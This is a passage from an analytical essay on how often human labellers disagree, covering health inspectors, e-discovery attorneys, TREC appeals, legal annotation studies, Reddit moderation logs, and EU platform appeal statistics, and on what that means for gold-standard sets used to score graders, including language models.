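The odds that inspectors agreed were about 1.5 times as high for critical violations, the ones more directly linked to foodborne illness, as for non-critical ones. Part of the difference between items comes from how often inspectors cite them, since inspectors can't disagree much about an item that hardly anyone cites. After adjusting for citation rates, Ashwood and colleagues found that the odds of agreement were about 1.8 times as high for critical violations. If inspectors disagreed on 4% of verdicts about a non-critical item, they would disagree on about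 2.3% for a critical item that they cite equally often. The county later based its restaurant ratings on critical violations alone. A gold set restricted in the same way would contain fewer disputed labels, but it would not test a grader on non-critical items.

### What peer review changed

At their weekly meetings, the inspectors discussed the items that pairs had scored differently, and the department wrote guidance on the most confusing ones. To measure the effect, Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to cite 17% to 19% more violations. The increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite, so the gap between strict and lenient inspectors narrowed.

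Ho and Elias write that substantial variability remained after the trial. Separate evidence from the county suggests that much of this variability comes from lasting differences in inspectors' thresholds. Ashwood and colleagues found that when inspectors moved to new areas, their average scores stayed close to their own earlier averages, and differences between areas were small by comparison.

Ho describes the extra citations as violations "detected", which suggests that the lenient inspectors had been missing things. They may have been, but the trial had no independent record of which violations were present. Citations would also have risen if the discussions had only moved everyone towards the stricter inspectors' threshold. A joint visit shows that two inspectors disagree about the same kitchen, but not whether one overlooked a hazard or the other cited something harmless.

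In some cases the department itself accepts either verdict. Elias recreates one of the weekly discussions, about a rule that lets kitchens keep certain foods unheated and unchilled for up to four hours. The kitchen must have written procedures, start with food at a safe temperature, and mark it so that staff know when to discard it. In one scenario, chicken sits at 120°F with no procedures, no discard time and no known starting temperature. The inspector must record a violation. In another, the kitchen marks every container of cooked meat correctly, but the person in charge, who says that staff throw away any leftovers, can't find the written procedures. Because this is the first time inspectors have found the kitchen using the rule, the inspector "could" pass it and ask for the procedures by the next visit.

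The guidance allows either judgment about the meat but only one about the chicken, so only a disagreement about the chicken would mean that one inspector was wrong. The 60% figure does not distinguish between the two kinds of disagreement.

Two inspectors in the same kitchen may also examine different things. One veteran inspector routinely asked delis to take apart their meat slicers, which can look spotless but be filthy inside. A comparison based on documents avoids this problem because every reader has the same text.

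### Seven teams of attorneys

In a lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that the other side is entitled to request. Attorneys read the files and mark each document as "responsive" if it falls within the request. In *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, Barnett and Godjevac analyse a case in which seven teams of attorneys separately marked the same files.

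The study began when a company wanted to choose one of five document-review vendors and planned to score them against a law firm's labels. The results were inconclusive, so the company had a second law firm label the documents too. Each team had between six and seventeen attorneys. The first law firm and the company gave every team about three hours of training on the subject, and every team had the same coding manual and review protocol. The attorneys gave one verdict to each "family", meaning an email with its attachments, and each team ran its usual quality checks before submitting its labels. Barnett and Godjevac removed families with technical problems or inconsistent labels, which left 12,130.

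All seven teams agreed on 43% of the families, marking 9% responsive and 34% non-responsive. One team dissented on another 20%, and two teams dissented on 17%. The remaining 19% split four to three. Individual teams marked between 23% and 54% of the families responsive.

As with the inspections, the headline figure depends on the unit. Seven teams are much less likely to all agree than two are, and pairs of teams agreed on 75% of families on average, with kappas from 0.34 to 0.70. A grader that always gave the majority verdict would agree with the teams on 84% of families on average, the highest average any grader could reach.

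The counts also show how much of the disagreement could come from different thresholds. The team that Barnett and Godjevac call B marked 54% of families responsive and the team they call D marked 23%, so the two had to disagree on at least 31%, and they disagreed on 34%. B marked 3,976 families responsive that D did not, and D marked only 205 that B did not, which is almost exactly the pattern of the forum's strict and lenient moderators.

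Teams C and G, by contrast, marked similar shares of families responsive, 37% and 40%, but disagreed on 26% of all families, with 1,733 disagreements in one direction and 1,408 in the other. Across all 21 pairs of teams, disagreement averaged 25 percentage points, of which 14 come from differences in the teams' overall shares. The other 11 come from disagreements in opposite directions, which cancel out in those shares. Some of these may still reflect different thresholds, because each team divided its documents among several attorneys, and a strict team can include a lenient reader.

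Barnett and Godjevac emphasise differences in reviewers' thresholds. They argue that relevance is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no label forces each reviewer to choose a threshold. Three hours of training is meant to give everyone the same one, but they think no affordable amount of quality control would do so perfectly. However, careless reading could produce many of the same splits, and we cannot tell the two causes apart by counting votes.

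They also had a commercial interest, since both worked for Autonomy, a company with an e-discovery consulting business. They recommend that software sort the clear documents and leave the ambiguous ones to people, and low agreement among attorneys strengthens the case for doing so. Their commercial interest is a reason to be more wary of the recommendation than of the counts, which they publish for every pair of teams.

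Their comparison with earlier research needs a correction. They report that two teams in a 2010 study by Roitblat and colleagues agreed with an original review on 76% and 72% of documents, much like the seven teams, but they can't explain why Ellen Voorhees found "overlaps" of only 42% to 49% in 2000. Her figures are lower because she measured the share of documents that both assessors called relevant out of those that at least one of them did, which leaves out the documents that both rejected. By this measure, the agreement between teams A and B falls from 75% to 55%, and between B and D from 66% to 38%. Voorhees's assessors were therefore well within the range of the seven teams.

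### A test without a gold standard

The company decided that neither law firm's labels were accurate enough to serve as a gold standard, so it could not rank the vendors. Barnett and Godjevac identify the teams only by letter, but their counts show how much the ranking could depend on which firm's labels were used as the standard. Suppose B and D were the law firms and the other five teams the vendors.

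| Vendor | Share marked responsive | Agreement with B (54% responsive) | Agreement with D (23% responsive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 27% | 72% | 80% |
| A | 32% | 75% | 75% |
| C | 37% | 75% | 72% |
| G | 40% | 75% | 67% |
| F | 50% | 85% | 68% |

When D supplies the gold labels instead of B, Team E moves from last to first and Team F drops from first to fourth. A vendor's score depends mostly on how close its threshold is to the law firm's, and the same would be true of an AI grader in this test.

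Pooling the verdicts does not necessarily solve this. As Barnett and Godjevac point out, counting a family as responsive only when all seven teams said so would have favoured the teams that marked the fewest. A majority vote would be less extreme, but its threshold would still depend on which teams took part. Somebody would have had to decide what the request required before they could say which threshold was right, and the two law firms had given different answers.

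### Legal training and the wording of the question

A small 2010 experiment by Wang and Soergel, which Barnett and Godjevac describe, tested whether a legal background makes a difference to document review. Four law students and four students of library and information science reviewed the same documents. Kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 among the law students, from 0.30 to 0.54 among the library students, and from 0.47 to 0.61 between the two groups. The law students may have had a slight advantage, but the ranges overlap and each group had only four people, so the difference is weak evidence that a legal background matters.

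Legal training seems to affect how people treat a rule's wording. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), by Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, tested the dispute between Hart and Fuller by asking ordinary people to judge cases in which a rule's text and purpose could conflict. Both affected the verdicts, but text had more influence overall. People gave more weight to purpose when the conditions encouraged a spontaneous answer, and more weight to text when they encouraged analysis. A larger study by Hannikainen and colleagues, *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022), found that legal experts relied on the text more than laypeople did and were more willing to set aside their moral view of the act.

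Experts who share a habit of following the text should agree more often, at least where the text is clear. They could unanimously exclude Fuller's war memorial from the park. A gold set would then record the memorial as an easy case, even though the dispute is about whether the text should decide such cases.

People's preferences can also bias their answers about which cases are arguable. In *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani surveyed nearly 1,000 law students about the meaning of statutes. When they asked whether a statute seemed ambiguous to the students themselves, the answers depended strongly on which policy outcome each student preferred. This bias did not appear when they asked whether ordinary readers would likely read the text the same way. A forum that wants its moderators to flag arguable posts would probably do better to ask them whether other moderators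 would disagree than whether the rule seems unclear to them.

Instructions can change how much people agree even when the people and the cases stay the same. Barnett and Godjevac cite a 2008 study by Uzuner and colleagues in which two lung specialists classified patients' smoking status from hospital discharge summaries. Their agreement was 0.93 when they went by what the text explicitly stated and 0.73 when they used their own understanding of it. But a doctor may correctly infer that a patient smokes from a summary that never says so, so the instruction that gives higher agreement may give less useful labels.

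The same person may also judge the same case differently on a second occasion. Resnik and colleagues (2006), in another study that Barnett and Godjevac cite, measured how consistently professional coders assigned diagnosis codes to radiology notes. Different coders agreed 47% of the time, and coders who coded the same notes twice agreed with themselves only 64% of the time. Both figures would be higher for a yes-or-no rule, because these coders had thousands of codes to choose from. Still, much of the disagreement between two coders would have arisen even if one person had done the work twice. The King County inspectors and the seven teams of attorneys judged each case only once, so we can't tell how much of their disagreement came from this kind of inconsistency and how much from settled differences of opinion.

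## Re-examined disagreements: mistake or arguable case?

To separate careless reading from real differences of opinion, someone has to reread each case on which labellers disagreed alongside the rule and decide whether only one verdict is defensible or both are. Grossman and Cormack (2011) did this in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, using documents that reviewers had labelled for a mock lawsuit.

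The journal version, *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (2012), begins with a game. Eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, looked at 25 drawings of the letter T and picked those that were taller than wide, without using a ruler. Pairs of players agreed on anywhere from 12% to 100% of the drawings. Yet every T had a correct answer that a ruler could confirm, since its height and width differed by more than 5%. Two players who picked no Ts agreed with each other perfectly but were right on only 64% of the drawings. So the disagreement among the seven teams of attorneys doesn't prove that responsiveness is a matter of opinion. The game doesn't prove the opposite either, because there is no equivalent of a ruler for checking whether a document is responsive.

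### The appeals at TREC 2009

The documents came from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where competing teams searched emails from the energy company Enron for documents responsive to seven mock requests. Law students and contract attorneys first labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents per request, following written guidelines. The teams could then appeal against any label, and the senior lawyer who had written the guidelines for that request made the final ruling.

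The teams appealed 2,976 (6%) of the first-pass reviewers' 49,285 labels, and the senior lawyers overturned 2,652 (89%) of those. They overturned 29% of all "responsive" labels but only 2.6% of "non-responsive" ones. For a request about a type of commodity deal, they overturned 60% of the "responsive" labels. A grader scored against a gold set of those first-pass labels would have lost points for correct answers.

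To find out why the labels had changed, Grossman and Cormack sampled up to 50 overturned labels in each direction for each request, about 620 documents in all. For each request, one of them read every sampled document against the request and the guidelines and marked it as clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or arguable. Ambiguity explained very few of the disagreements, though they had expected it to explain most.

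| Senior lawyer's ruling | Ruling clearly right | Arguable | Ruling clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Non-responsive | 89% | 3% | 8% |

In about 95% of these disagreements, someone had made a mistake, usually the first-pass reviewer. The samples were about the same size whether a senior lawyer had overturned 50 labels or 882. If the samples are weighted by the number of overturned labels, the senior lawyer was clearly right in 88% of cases and clearly wrong in 8%, and the answer was arguable in 4%, so the sampling hardly affects the result.

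Some of the mistakes are hard to explain except as inattention. One request asked for documents about fantasy football, and a contract attorney marked this email as non-responsive: "You owe $80 for fantasy football. When can you pay?" Another reviewer marked an email about baseball as responsive to the same request. For a request about destroying documents, a reviewer marked as responsive an email that used "rip it to shreds" figuratively.

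Other documents are arguable. One email about a television show includes the line "I bet you probably watch that manly Monday night Football." The guidelines excluded jokes about football unless they referred to a specific player, team or game, and it is unclear whether this one does. Another email is about deleting redundant copies of some credit lists, which may or may not count as destroying documents.

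### Testing the conclusion

Whether a document is clear or arguable depends on the reader. Grossman and Cormack consider the email "I'll be shredding 'till 11am" clearly about destroying documents. But it doesn't mention documents, and "shredding" is also slang for snowboarding, so another reader might have called it arguable.

Neither reader was independent of the exercise. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for the request about destroying documents, and Cormack had competed in the exercise, so the sample probably included appeals that Cormack's team had won. They acknowledge this and have published the documents for others to check.

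They also ran a small test of the senior lawyer's reliability. Cormack reread 100 documents on which Grossman had overturned the first-pass label, and called nine of them arguable and Grossman's ruling on a tenth clearly wrong. Grossman then judged these ten again, in random order and without seeing the earlier verdicts. Grossman repeated five rulings, reversed three, and called two documents arguable. All three reversals went from non-responsive to responsive, which suggests a lower threshold on the second reading, although three documents are too few to be sure. One of the three was the email about redundant credit lists.

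The test shows that people can disagree about which cases are arguable. Cormack had put nine of the ten documents in that category and Grossman put two, with only one in common. If a second person had reread all 620 documents, the arguable share might have been noticeably higher or lower than 5%. The ten were the most contested of the 100 documents, so the test doesn't mean that half of a senior lawyer's rulings are unreliable.

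The selection of documents creates another problem. Grossman and Cormack assume that the teams mostly agreed with the labels they left alone, because they had an incentive to appeal against any they disagreed with. But a team had to explain its grounds for each appeal, and that effort was better spent on obvious mistakes than on borderline documents. No team appealed against any of the 6,860 "non-responsive" labels for a request about financial analysts. For every other request, the senior lawyers overturned at least 1.2% of such labels. At that rate, about 80 of the 6,860 would have been wrong.

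The review also left out the 324 appeals that the senior lawyers rejected. Even if all of those concerned arguable documents, only about 15% of all the appealed documents would be arguable. The labels that nobody appealed are a bigger uncertainty, because there are more than 46,000 of them.

Even a reliable figure for the share of disagreements that involve a slip would not carry over to other rules, because it depends on how many arguable cases the collection contains. Suppose two reviewers each slip on 2% of clear cases and disagree on half of the arguable ones. If 1% of 10,000 documents are arguable, they disagree on about 50 arguable documents and 388 clear ones, so 89% of their disagreements involve a slip. If 30% are arguable and the reviewers are just as careful, they disagree on 1,500 arguable documents and 274 clear ones, so only 15% of their disagreements involve a slip.

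At TREC, the first-pass reviewers marked only about 11% of documents as responsive, and most of the rest were probably easy to rule out. Reported forum posts are likely to include many more arguable cases, which may be one reason an audit of Reddit moderation found a much larger share of defensible disagreements.

### The dispute with Keeling and colleagues

In September 2020, Keeling and three colleagues published an article arguing that courts had read too much into research on software-assisted document review. Among the studies they criticized was Grossman and Cormack's earlier comparison of the best TREC teams with the first-pass reviewers. Keeling's group objected that people on the teams had checked the software's choices, so the results didn't show what software could do alone. They also objected to the appeals, because the first-pass reviewers had no say in them and the senior lawyers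 knew that overturning a label would help a team.

Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, whose full title ends with "Not So Fast". They called the criticisms erroneous but mostly declined to address them, pointing only to a later study of their own that they said supported the original findings. The rest of the reply concerns a mistake in one of Keeling's experiments, in which attorneys checked documents that software had selected as likely to be responsive. Keeling and colleagues had reported that this check raised the share of selected documents that were actually responsive from 80.69% to 96.4%, but Grossman and Cormack calculated that the second figure should be about 89%.

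In *Humans Against the Machines* (2021), Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues admitted the miscalculation and published the missing counts. According to these counts, the attorneys had raised the share from 77.84% to 85.98%, while the share of all responsive documents found fell from an assumed 75% to 71.57%. Keeling and colleagues maintained that human review improves the results.

So no one directly answered the objection to the appeals. The 2012 rereading partly answers it, because it relied on the documents instead of a count of successful appeals. But it would be more convincing if the person who reread the documents had no connection to TREC.

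The exchange also produced disagreements that nobody re-examined. The attorneys and the subject-matter experts who checked their work gave different verdicts on 251 of 1,602 documents, a raw agreement of 84% and a kappa of 0.47. Keeling and colleagues counted all 251 as mistakes by the attorneys, though some of the documents may have been arguable.

### Asking the labellers to look again

In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024) gave labellers a chance to recheck their own labels for slips, which nobody asked the first-pass reviewers at TREC to do. After more than ten rounds of training, eight third-year law students marked features such as obligations, prohibitions and rights in 200 provisions of EU law, with two or three students working on each feature. They then learned where they disagreed, but not what the others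 had marked, and could change their own labels without discussion. Finally, one of the researchers, acting as arbiter, corrected what looked like misapplications of the guidelines.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha at each stage for features that three students marked. The last column gives Cohen's kappa for each student's agreement with their own earlier labels when they relabeled 20 of the provisions.

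| Feature | First labels | After students' revision | After arbiter | Agreement with self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 | no examples |
| Obligations | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.39 to 0.56 |
| Powers | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 | too few examples |
| Rights | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| If-then statements | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.08 to 0.51 |

The improvement for prohibitions seems to come from students correcting slips. After rereading, one student went from marking nine prohibitions to thirteen, and another from eight to twelve. The students hardly changed how many powers they marked, though, and agreement on powers stayed low. They often disagreed about provisions such as "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework", which can be read as imposing a duty or as giving the states authority over others. Van Dijck and colleagues think their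 guidelines on powers need improvement.

The researchers had hoped the arbiter would remove mistakes and leave only genuine disagreements. When agreement rose to nearly perfect levels for many features, they concluded that the arbiter had probably also imposed a personal interpretation. We therefore can't tell from the final figures how many of the original disagreements were mistakes.

Letting the labellers discuss their differences has a similar drawback. In *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, Webber (2012) had two high-school students label documents for the TREC request about destroying documents. The students' agreement with each other (kappa) was about 0.52, whether they had only a one-sentence description of the request or also five pages of guidelines. When they reviewed the documents again together, it rose to between 0.95 and 0.99, but their agreement with the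 official labels was only about 0.67 to 0.69. One student had moved closer to the official labels, while the other had hardly moved on average. Webber suggests that the first may simply have adopted the second's view.

The EU study's method is less private when the labels are yes-or-no verdicts. If a forum tells one of two moderators that the other disagreed, it reveals the other's verdict. It could avoid this by mixing the disputed posts with posts on which the moderators agreed, so that a request to look again doesn't reveal whether they disagreed.

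### When labellers lack information

Rereading doesn't help if the labellers lack a fact they need. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), two experts in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant said a state had violated, the experts predicted whether the court would find a violation and highlighted the text that supported their prediction. Across the 76 pairs of case and article, the average kappa between their highlighted words was 0.24. One would expect much higher agreement on verdicts, since two lawyers can reach the same conclusion from different sentences.

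Xu and colleagues divide the possible causes of disagreement into those in the material and those in the annotator:

| Origin | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Genuine ambiguity | The law supports several interpretations |
| Material | How the text was produced | A repetitive or confusing account of the facts |
| Material | Missing context | No indication of which part of an article the applicant relied on |
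| Annotator | Noise | Careless marking, or a limitation of the software |
| Annotator | Subjectivity | Personal views or different training |
| Annotator | Change over time | The annotator's opinion or the case law has changed |

They then tested whether agreement was lower where they expected some of these causes. Missing context had the clearest effect. The experts knew which articles the applicant had invoked, but not which allegations were central. For allegations that the court's own database omitted, which are generally secondary, the average kappa was 0.09, compared with 0.28 for the others. Agreement was also lower for the right to a fair trial, which has many parts, and for cases with longer accounts of the facts.

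The evidence on legal ambiguity is weaker. Agreement was higher, not lower, in cases that had divided the judges. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have become settled since then. They also report that the experts' highlights matched better when their predictions differed, but this is hard to interpret because the data coding they describe would reverse the result. They assumed that carelessness was rare because they had worked closely with the experts, but did not test this by asking them to repeat any cases.

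### Labelling the same case twice

Asking people to label some cases twice can help show whether a disagreement comes from carelessness or from different readings of the rule. A careless labeller should contradict their own verdicts about as often as they contradict someone else's, while a labeller who reads the rule differently should repeat their own verdicts and keep disagreeing with the other person.

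Suppose each of two moderators has a settled verdict on every post and departs from it at random, at the same rate. Let A be how often a moderator repeats their own verdict and R how often the two moderators agree. If their settled verdicts differ on a share d of posts, they agree at rate A on the other posts and at rate 1 − A on these:

R = (1 − d)A + d(1 − A), so d = (A − R) / (2A − 1)

If the moderators agree with themselves on 90% of posts and with each other on 80%, their settled verdicts differ on 12.5% of posts. If they instead agree with themselves on only 80%, their settled verdicts are the same on every post, and all of the disagreement comes from inconsistency.

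Each student labeled rights consistently, but the students agreed less with each other, which is the pattern of a settled difference. The evidence is thin, though, because each student found only one to three rights in the 20 repeated provisions. Another task in the same study, marking references to law, provides a clearer example. One student counted technical standards as law and another did not, although the study's task description lists standards among its examples. A forum that discovers a difference like this can resolve it by reminding its moderators what the rule covers.

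For the if-then statements, one student had a kappa of −0.08 with their own earlier labels but 0.71 and 0.79 with the other two students' first labels. In the model above, two people never agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves, so the student seems to have worked differently the second time. Van Dijck and colleagues argue that carelessness would also have lowered the student's agreement with the others, and conclude that the students saw more than one valid answer. But that agreement only shows that the student was careful the first time. The second round came after the students had finished all 200 provisions, so fatigue or a new habit could also explain the change.

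Consistency doesn't show that a verdict is defensible, either, because a repeated mistake can look like a settled opinion. A moderator who has forgotten an exception to the harassment rule will make the same mistake every time, and one who always skims long posts may do the same. A moderator who remembers the first verdict may repeat it without rereading the post.

The test can also make an arguable case look like carelessness. A conscientious moderator who finds both verdicts defensible may choose one today and the other next month, as Grossman did with the email about the credit lists. To tell carelessness from an arguable case, the forum would have to ask for reasons as well as verdicts. A moderator who made a mistake should be able to point to what they missed, whereas one who changed their mind about an arguable post can still defend the first verdict.

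## Moderation logs: decisions that other moderators reversed

Moderation logs cover far more cases than any experiment, and they record when one moderator reverses another's decision. For *The Gray Area*, Alipour and colleagues collected five years of logs from 24 Reddit communities, or subreddits. The logs contain 4,272,178 approvals and removals of about 3.7 million comments. The 783 human moderators took 55.9% of these actions. Bots, including AutoModerator, which can remove comments containing particular keywords, took the rest.

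In this study, a case is a comment and every logged action on it. A case is disputed if at least two moderators, including bots, acted on it and the log shows both an approval and a removal. In the study's example, AutoModerator removes a comment because of a word filter, a human approves it, and a second human removes it again.

The two decisions in a dispute usually aren't independent, because the second moderator can see that someone has already removed the comment. The count excludes moderators' reversals of their own decisions, so it misses the mistakes they catch themselves. Some reversals are about a whole conversation rather than a particular comment. Almost 40% of the comments entered the log because moderators had put an entire conversation under review. If one moderator hides a heated thread and another restores it the next day, every comment in it counts as disputed.

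### Counts that do not fit together

Alipour and colleagues report that disputed cases account for 578,251 actions, 13.54% of the total, and describe this as one in seven cases. But every disputed case has at least two actions, so these actions can cover at most about 289,000 comments, which is 8% of the 3.7 million, or one in thirteen.

The split between humans and bots is harder to make sense of. The study reports that 53.86% of disputed cases involved only human moderators and 46.14% at least one bot, and the published abstract of *The Gray Area* likewise puts the share with automated decisions at almost half. The study also sorts disputes by who acted first and last:

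| First to act | Last to act | Share of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | Human | 87.00% |
| Human | Human | 7.79% |
| Bot | Bot | 4.47% |
| Human | Bot | 0.73% |

A dispute that involves only humans must begin and end with a human action, so at most 7.79% of disputes can be of this kind. The 53.86% figure must therefore measure something else, most likely the share of actions taken by humans in disputed cases. If every dispute had exactly two actions, the sequences in the table would imply that humans took 51.7% of the actions, and a few third actions by humans could account for the difference.

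On this reading, bots started about 91% of disputes. Disputes that began and ended with a human affected at most about 22,500 comments, or 0.6% of the total. Disagreements between humans are somewhat more common than this, because some bot-started disputes also include two humans who disagree, as in the study's example.

Most of the remaining disputes are humans undoing automated removals. In 93.46% of cases where a bot acted first and a human last, a human approval directly followed the bot's removal. Alipour and colleagues call this overmoderation by bots. The term fits a bad keyword filter, but some moderators use filters to hold comments until a human can check them. One subreddit announced that it was filtering all comments by default, so a moderator who approves a harmless comment there is completing the review, not overruling anyone.

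### Which rules attract disputes

Alipour and colleagues compared types of rule using the reasons that moderators and bots had logged, which were interpretable for only 594,000 comments. They grouped 29,000 distinct reasons into 472 clusters and assigned each cluster to a type of rule by hand. They left out comments from conversations that moderators had reviewed as a whole.

Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech (9% of disputed cases), brigading (8%) and harassment (7%) were also more common among disputed cases. Brigading is when users of one subreddit move into another to manipulate its discussions. Rules about format, links and spam were more common among undisputed cases, and format alone made up almost 11% of them. This makes sense, since a minimum comment length leaves little to interpret, while trolling depends on what the author intended.

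These percentages are not dispute rates. If 8% of all the cases with reasons were disputed, the trolling figures would imply that only about 15% of trolling decisions were disputed.

A high dispute rate also doesn't show that a rule is unclear. AutoModerator removed a joke about being a "fellow europoor" because the word was on a list of racist terms. In another subreddit, it removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a ban on transgender topics included the letters "tren". Nobody reading the second comment would defend its removal, yet the case counts as disputed.

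Moderators don't reverse every bad removal, so some count as undisputed in the logs. In political subreddits, filters for words such as "idiot" removed comments like "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot", and human moderators rarely reversed those removals. The logs alone can't separate bad decisions from arguable ones, but a separate audit of Reddit moderation compared decisions with the text of the rules.

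### Seniority

Alipour and colleagues also examined 11,587 pairs of contradictory actions by human moderators whose joining dates they could find. On average, the moderator who reversed a decision had 51 more days of experience than the one who made it (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days). They conclude that experts are correcting less experienced colleagues.

The gap is real but small for moderators who joined over a span of thirteen years, and with an average of 51 days, the junior moderator could still have made many of the reversals. The study counts experience up to the date of each action, so any delay before a reversal also adds to the gap. Junior moderators may also hesitate to overrule senior ones, which would produce a gap even if both were right equally often.

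### Model scores on disputed comments

Alipour and colleagues then tested six language models on 24,000 cases, 1,000 from each subreddit. Half were disputed, and within each half equal numbers ended in approval and removal. Each model received the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to choose whether to approve or remove the comment. The last logged action counted as the correct answer.

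The scores are macro-F1, the average of a model's F1 on approvals and its F1 on removals. With equal numbers of each, random guessing scores about 0.50, and always giving the same verdict scores 0.33.

| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed, with a bot | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
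| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

A perfect grader might do no better than Llama 70B's 0.51 on human disputes. As before, let p be the chance that a moderator gives the better-supported verdict. If two interchangeable moderators judge a comment separately, the chance that only the first gives that verdict is p(1 − p), and the chance that only the second does is the same. So when they disagree, the last verdict is equally likely to be the better or the worse one, even if p is 0.9 and the case is fairly clear. A grader that always gives the better-supported verdict would therefore match the last action half the time.

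Real reversals are probably right more often than that, since the second moderator had some reason to step in. Still, part of the drop from 0.61 to 0.51 comes from how the study selects and labels disputed cases, so it would occur with any grader.

Treating the last action as correct also distorts the scores on undisputed cases. When a comment has only one logged action, that action counts as correct even if nobody checked it. A tired moderator's mistake then becomes the right answer, as does the filter's removal of the comment about scrolling like an idiot.

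Even the best score on undisputed human decisions is only 0.11 above guessing, which suggests that a comment's text often isn't enough to predict what a moderator did. The models' input left out the rest of the thread and the commenter's history. Much stronger models now exist, but testing them on this data would involve the same labels and the same missing context.

Alipour and colleagues argue that human disputes are inherently harder, and support this with pointwise V-information. This measure compares the probability a trained model assigns to the final verdict after reading the comment with the probability based only on how common each verdict is. The text helped less in human disputes than in undisputed human decisions. However, it also helped less in undisputed cases involving a bot, where no moderators had disagreed.

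The measure shows how predictable the final verdict is from the text. A wrong label or missing context lowers it just as an ambiguous rule does. One of the human disputes with a very low value concerns a comment that begins "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and was ultimately removed, though nothing in the comment explains why.

### Why a reversal rate is not a disagreement rate

A disagreement between two moderators appears in the logs only if both act on the same comment. The 4.27 million actions cover about 3.7 million comments, so at most about 570,000 comments, or 15%, can have more than one action. The logs contain no second opinion on the other 85%. A moderator who reads a removed comment and lets the removal stand may also leave no record.

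Suppose two moderators judging separately would disagree on 10% of a forum's 10,000 posts, but only 500 posts get a second look. If the forum picks those 500 at random, the second moderator reverses about 50 decisions, which is 10% of the second looks but 0.5% of all posts. If the forum instead reviews posts that drew complaints, and moderators disagree on half of those, there are 250 reversals, which is 50% of the second looks and 2.5% of all posts. Only the reversal rate among randomly chosen posts matches the true disagreement rate of 10%, and only if the second moderator judges each post without knowing the first verdict.

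*Venire* (2024) warns that well-intentioned moderation teams may have inconsistencies they never detect. It proposes a system that uses a model to predict which cases moderators would disagree about and sends those cases to a panel. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but the panel's disagreement rate would again describe only the selected cases. A forum that wants to know how often its moderators disagree also needs a random sample of cases.

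The choice of subreddits also introduces selection. All 24 had opted into publishing their logs, and most were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. Each also needed at least 250 disputed cases ending in approval and 250 ending in removal, so communities with few disputes were excluded. Alipour and colleagues dropped all log entries after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the logs cover moderation with keyword filters rather than language models.

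### Appeals against platforms

Large platforms publish reversal figures too, because the European Union's Digital Services Act lets users contest moderation decisions, either through the platform or through an independent out-of-court body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through internal complaints. In the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard uses official data to calculate a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025. YouTube reversed 9.6% of its contested decisions, TikTok 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%.

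These are shares of the decisions that somebody contested. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) also includes the number of removals, so one can see how much the choice of denominator matters. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU. Users filed 2.25 million complaints, and Facebook restored 786,034 items. That is 35% of complaints but 3.3% of removals. (Some complaints concern removals from earlier periods, so the shares are approximate.)

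| Reason for removal | Removals by automation | Complaints per 100 removals | Restored, share of complaints | Restored, share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14 | 55% | 7.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23 | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 99% | 4 | 27% | 1.0% |
| All removals | 81% | 9 | 35% | 3.3% |

The share of complaints that succeed seems to be a poor measure of how unclear a rule is. By that measure, the nudity rule is far less clear than the rules on harassment and hate speech, and the spam rule is also less clear than those two. In the Reddit logs, however, the spam rule appears clearer than the rules on harassment and hate speech. Automation probably explains some of the differences in success rates, since software made nearly all of the nudity removals and few of the harassment ones. Users also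 differ in how readily they complain. Spammers rarely do, so the few complaints about spam removals may come largely from people whose posts weren't spam.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram worldwide was a mistake. If that rate held for the EU removals in the table, about 2.4 million of them would have been mistakes, three times as many as Facebook restored. Meta cautions that some restored posts had not been removed by mistake and that some mistaken removals are never reversed. Mistakes can also rise for reasons unrelated to the rules, as in late 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

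Similarly, in the half-year when TikTok reversed 46.2% of contested decisions, it reported 97.6% precision for its automated decisions, according to Social Media Today. Both figures can be right if users mostly contest the mistakes. Probably few of the reversals were disagreements between two people, because automation handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review. That share was 94.1% in the first half of 2026, Social Media Today reports.

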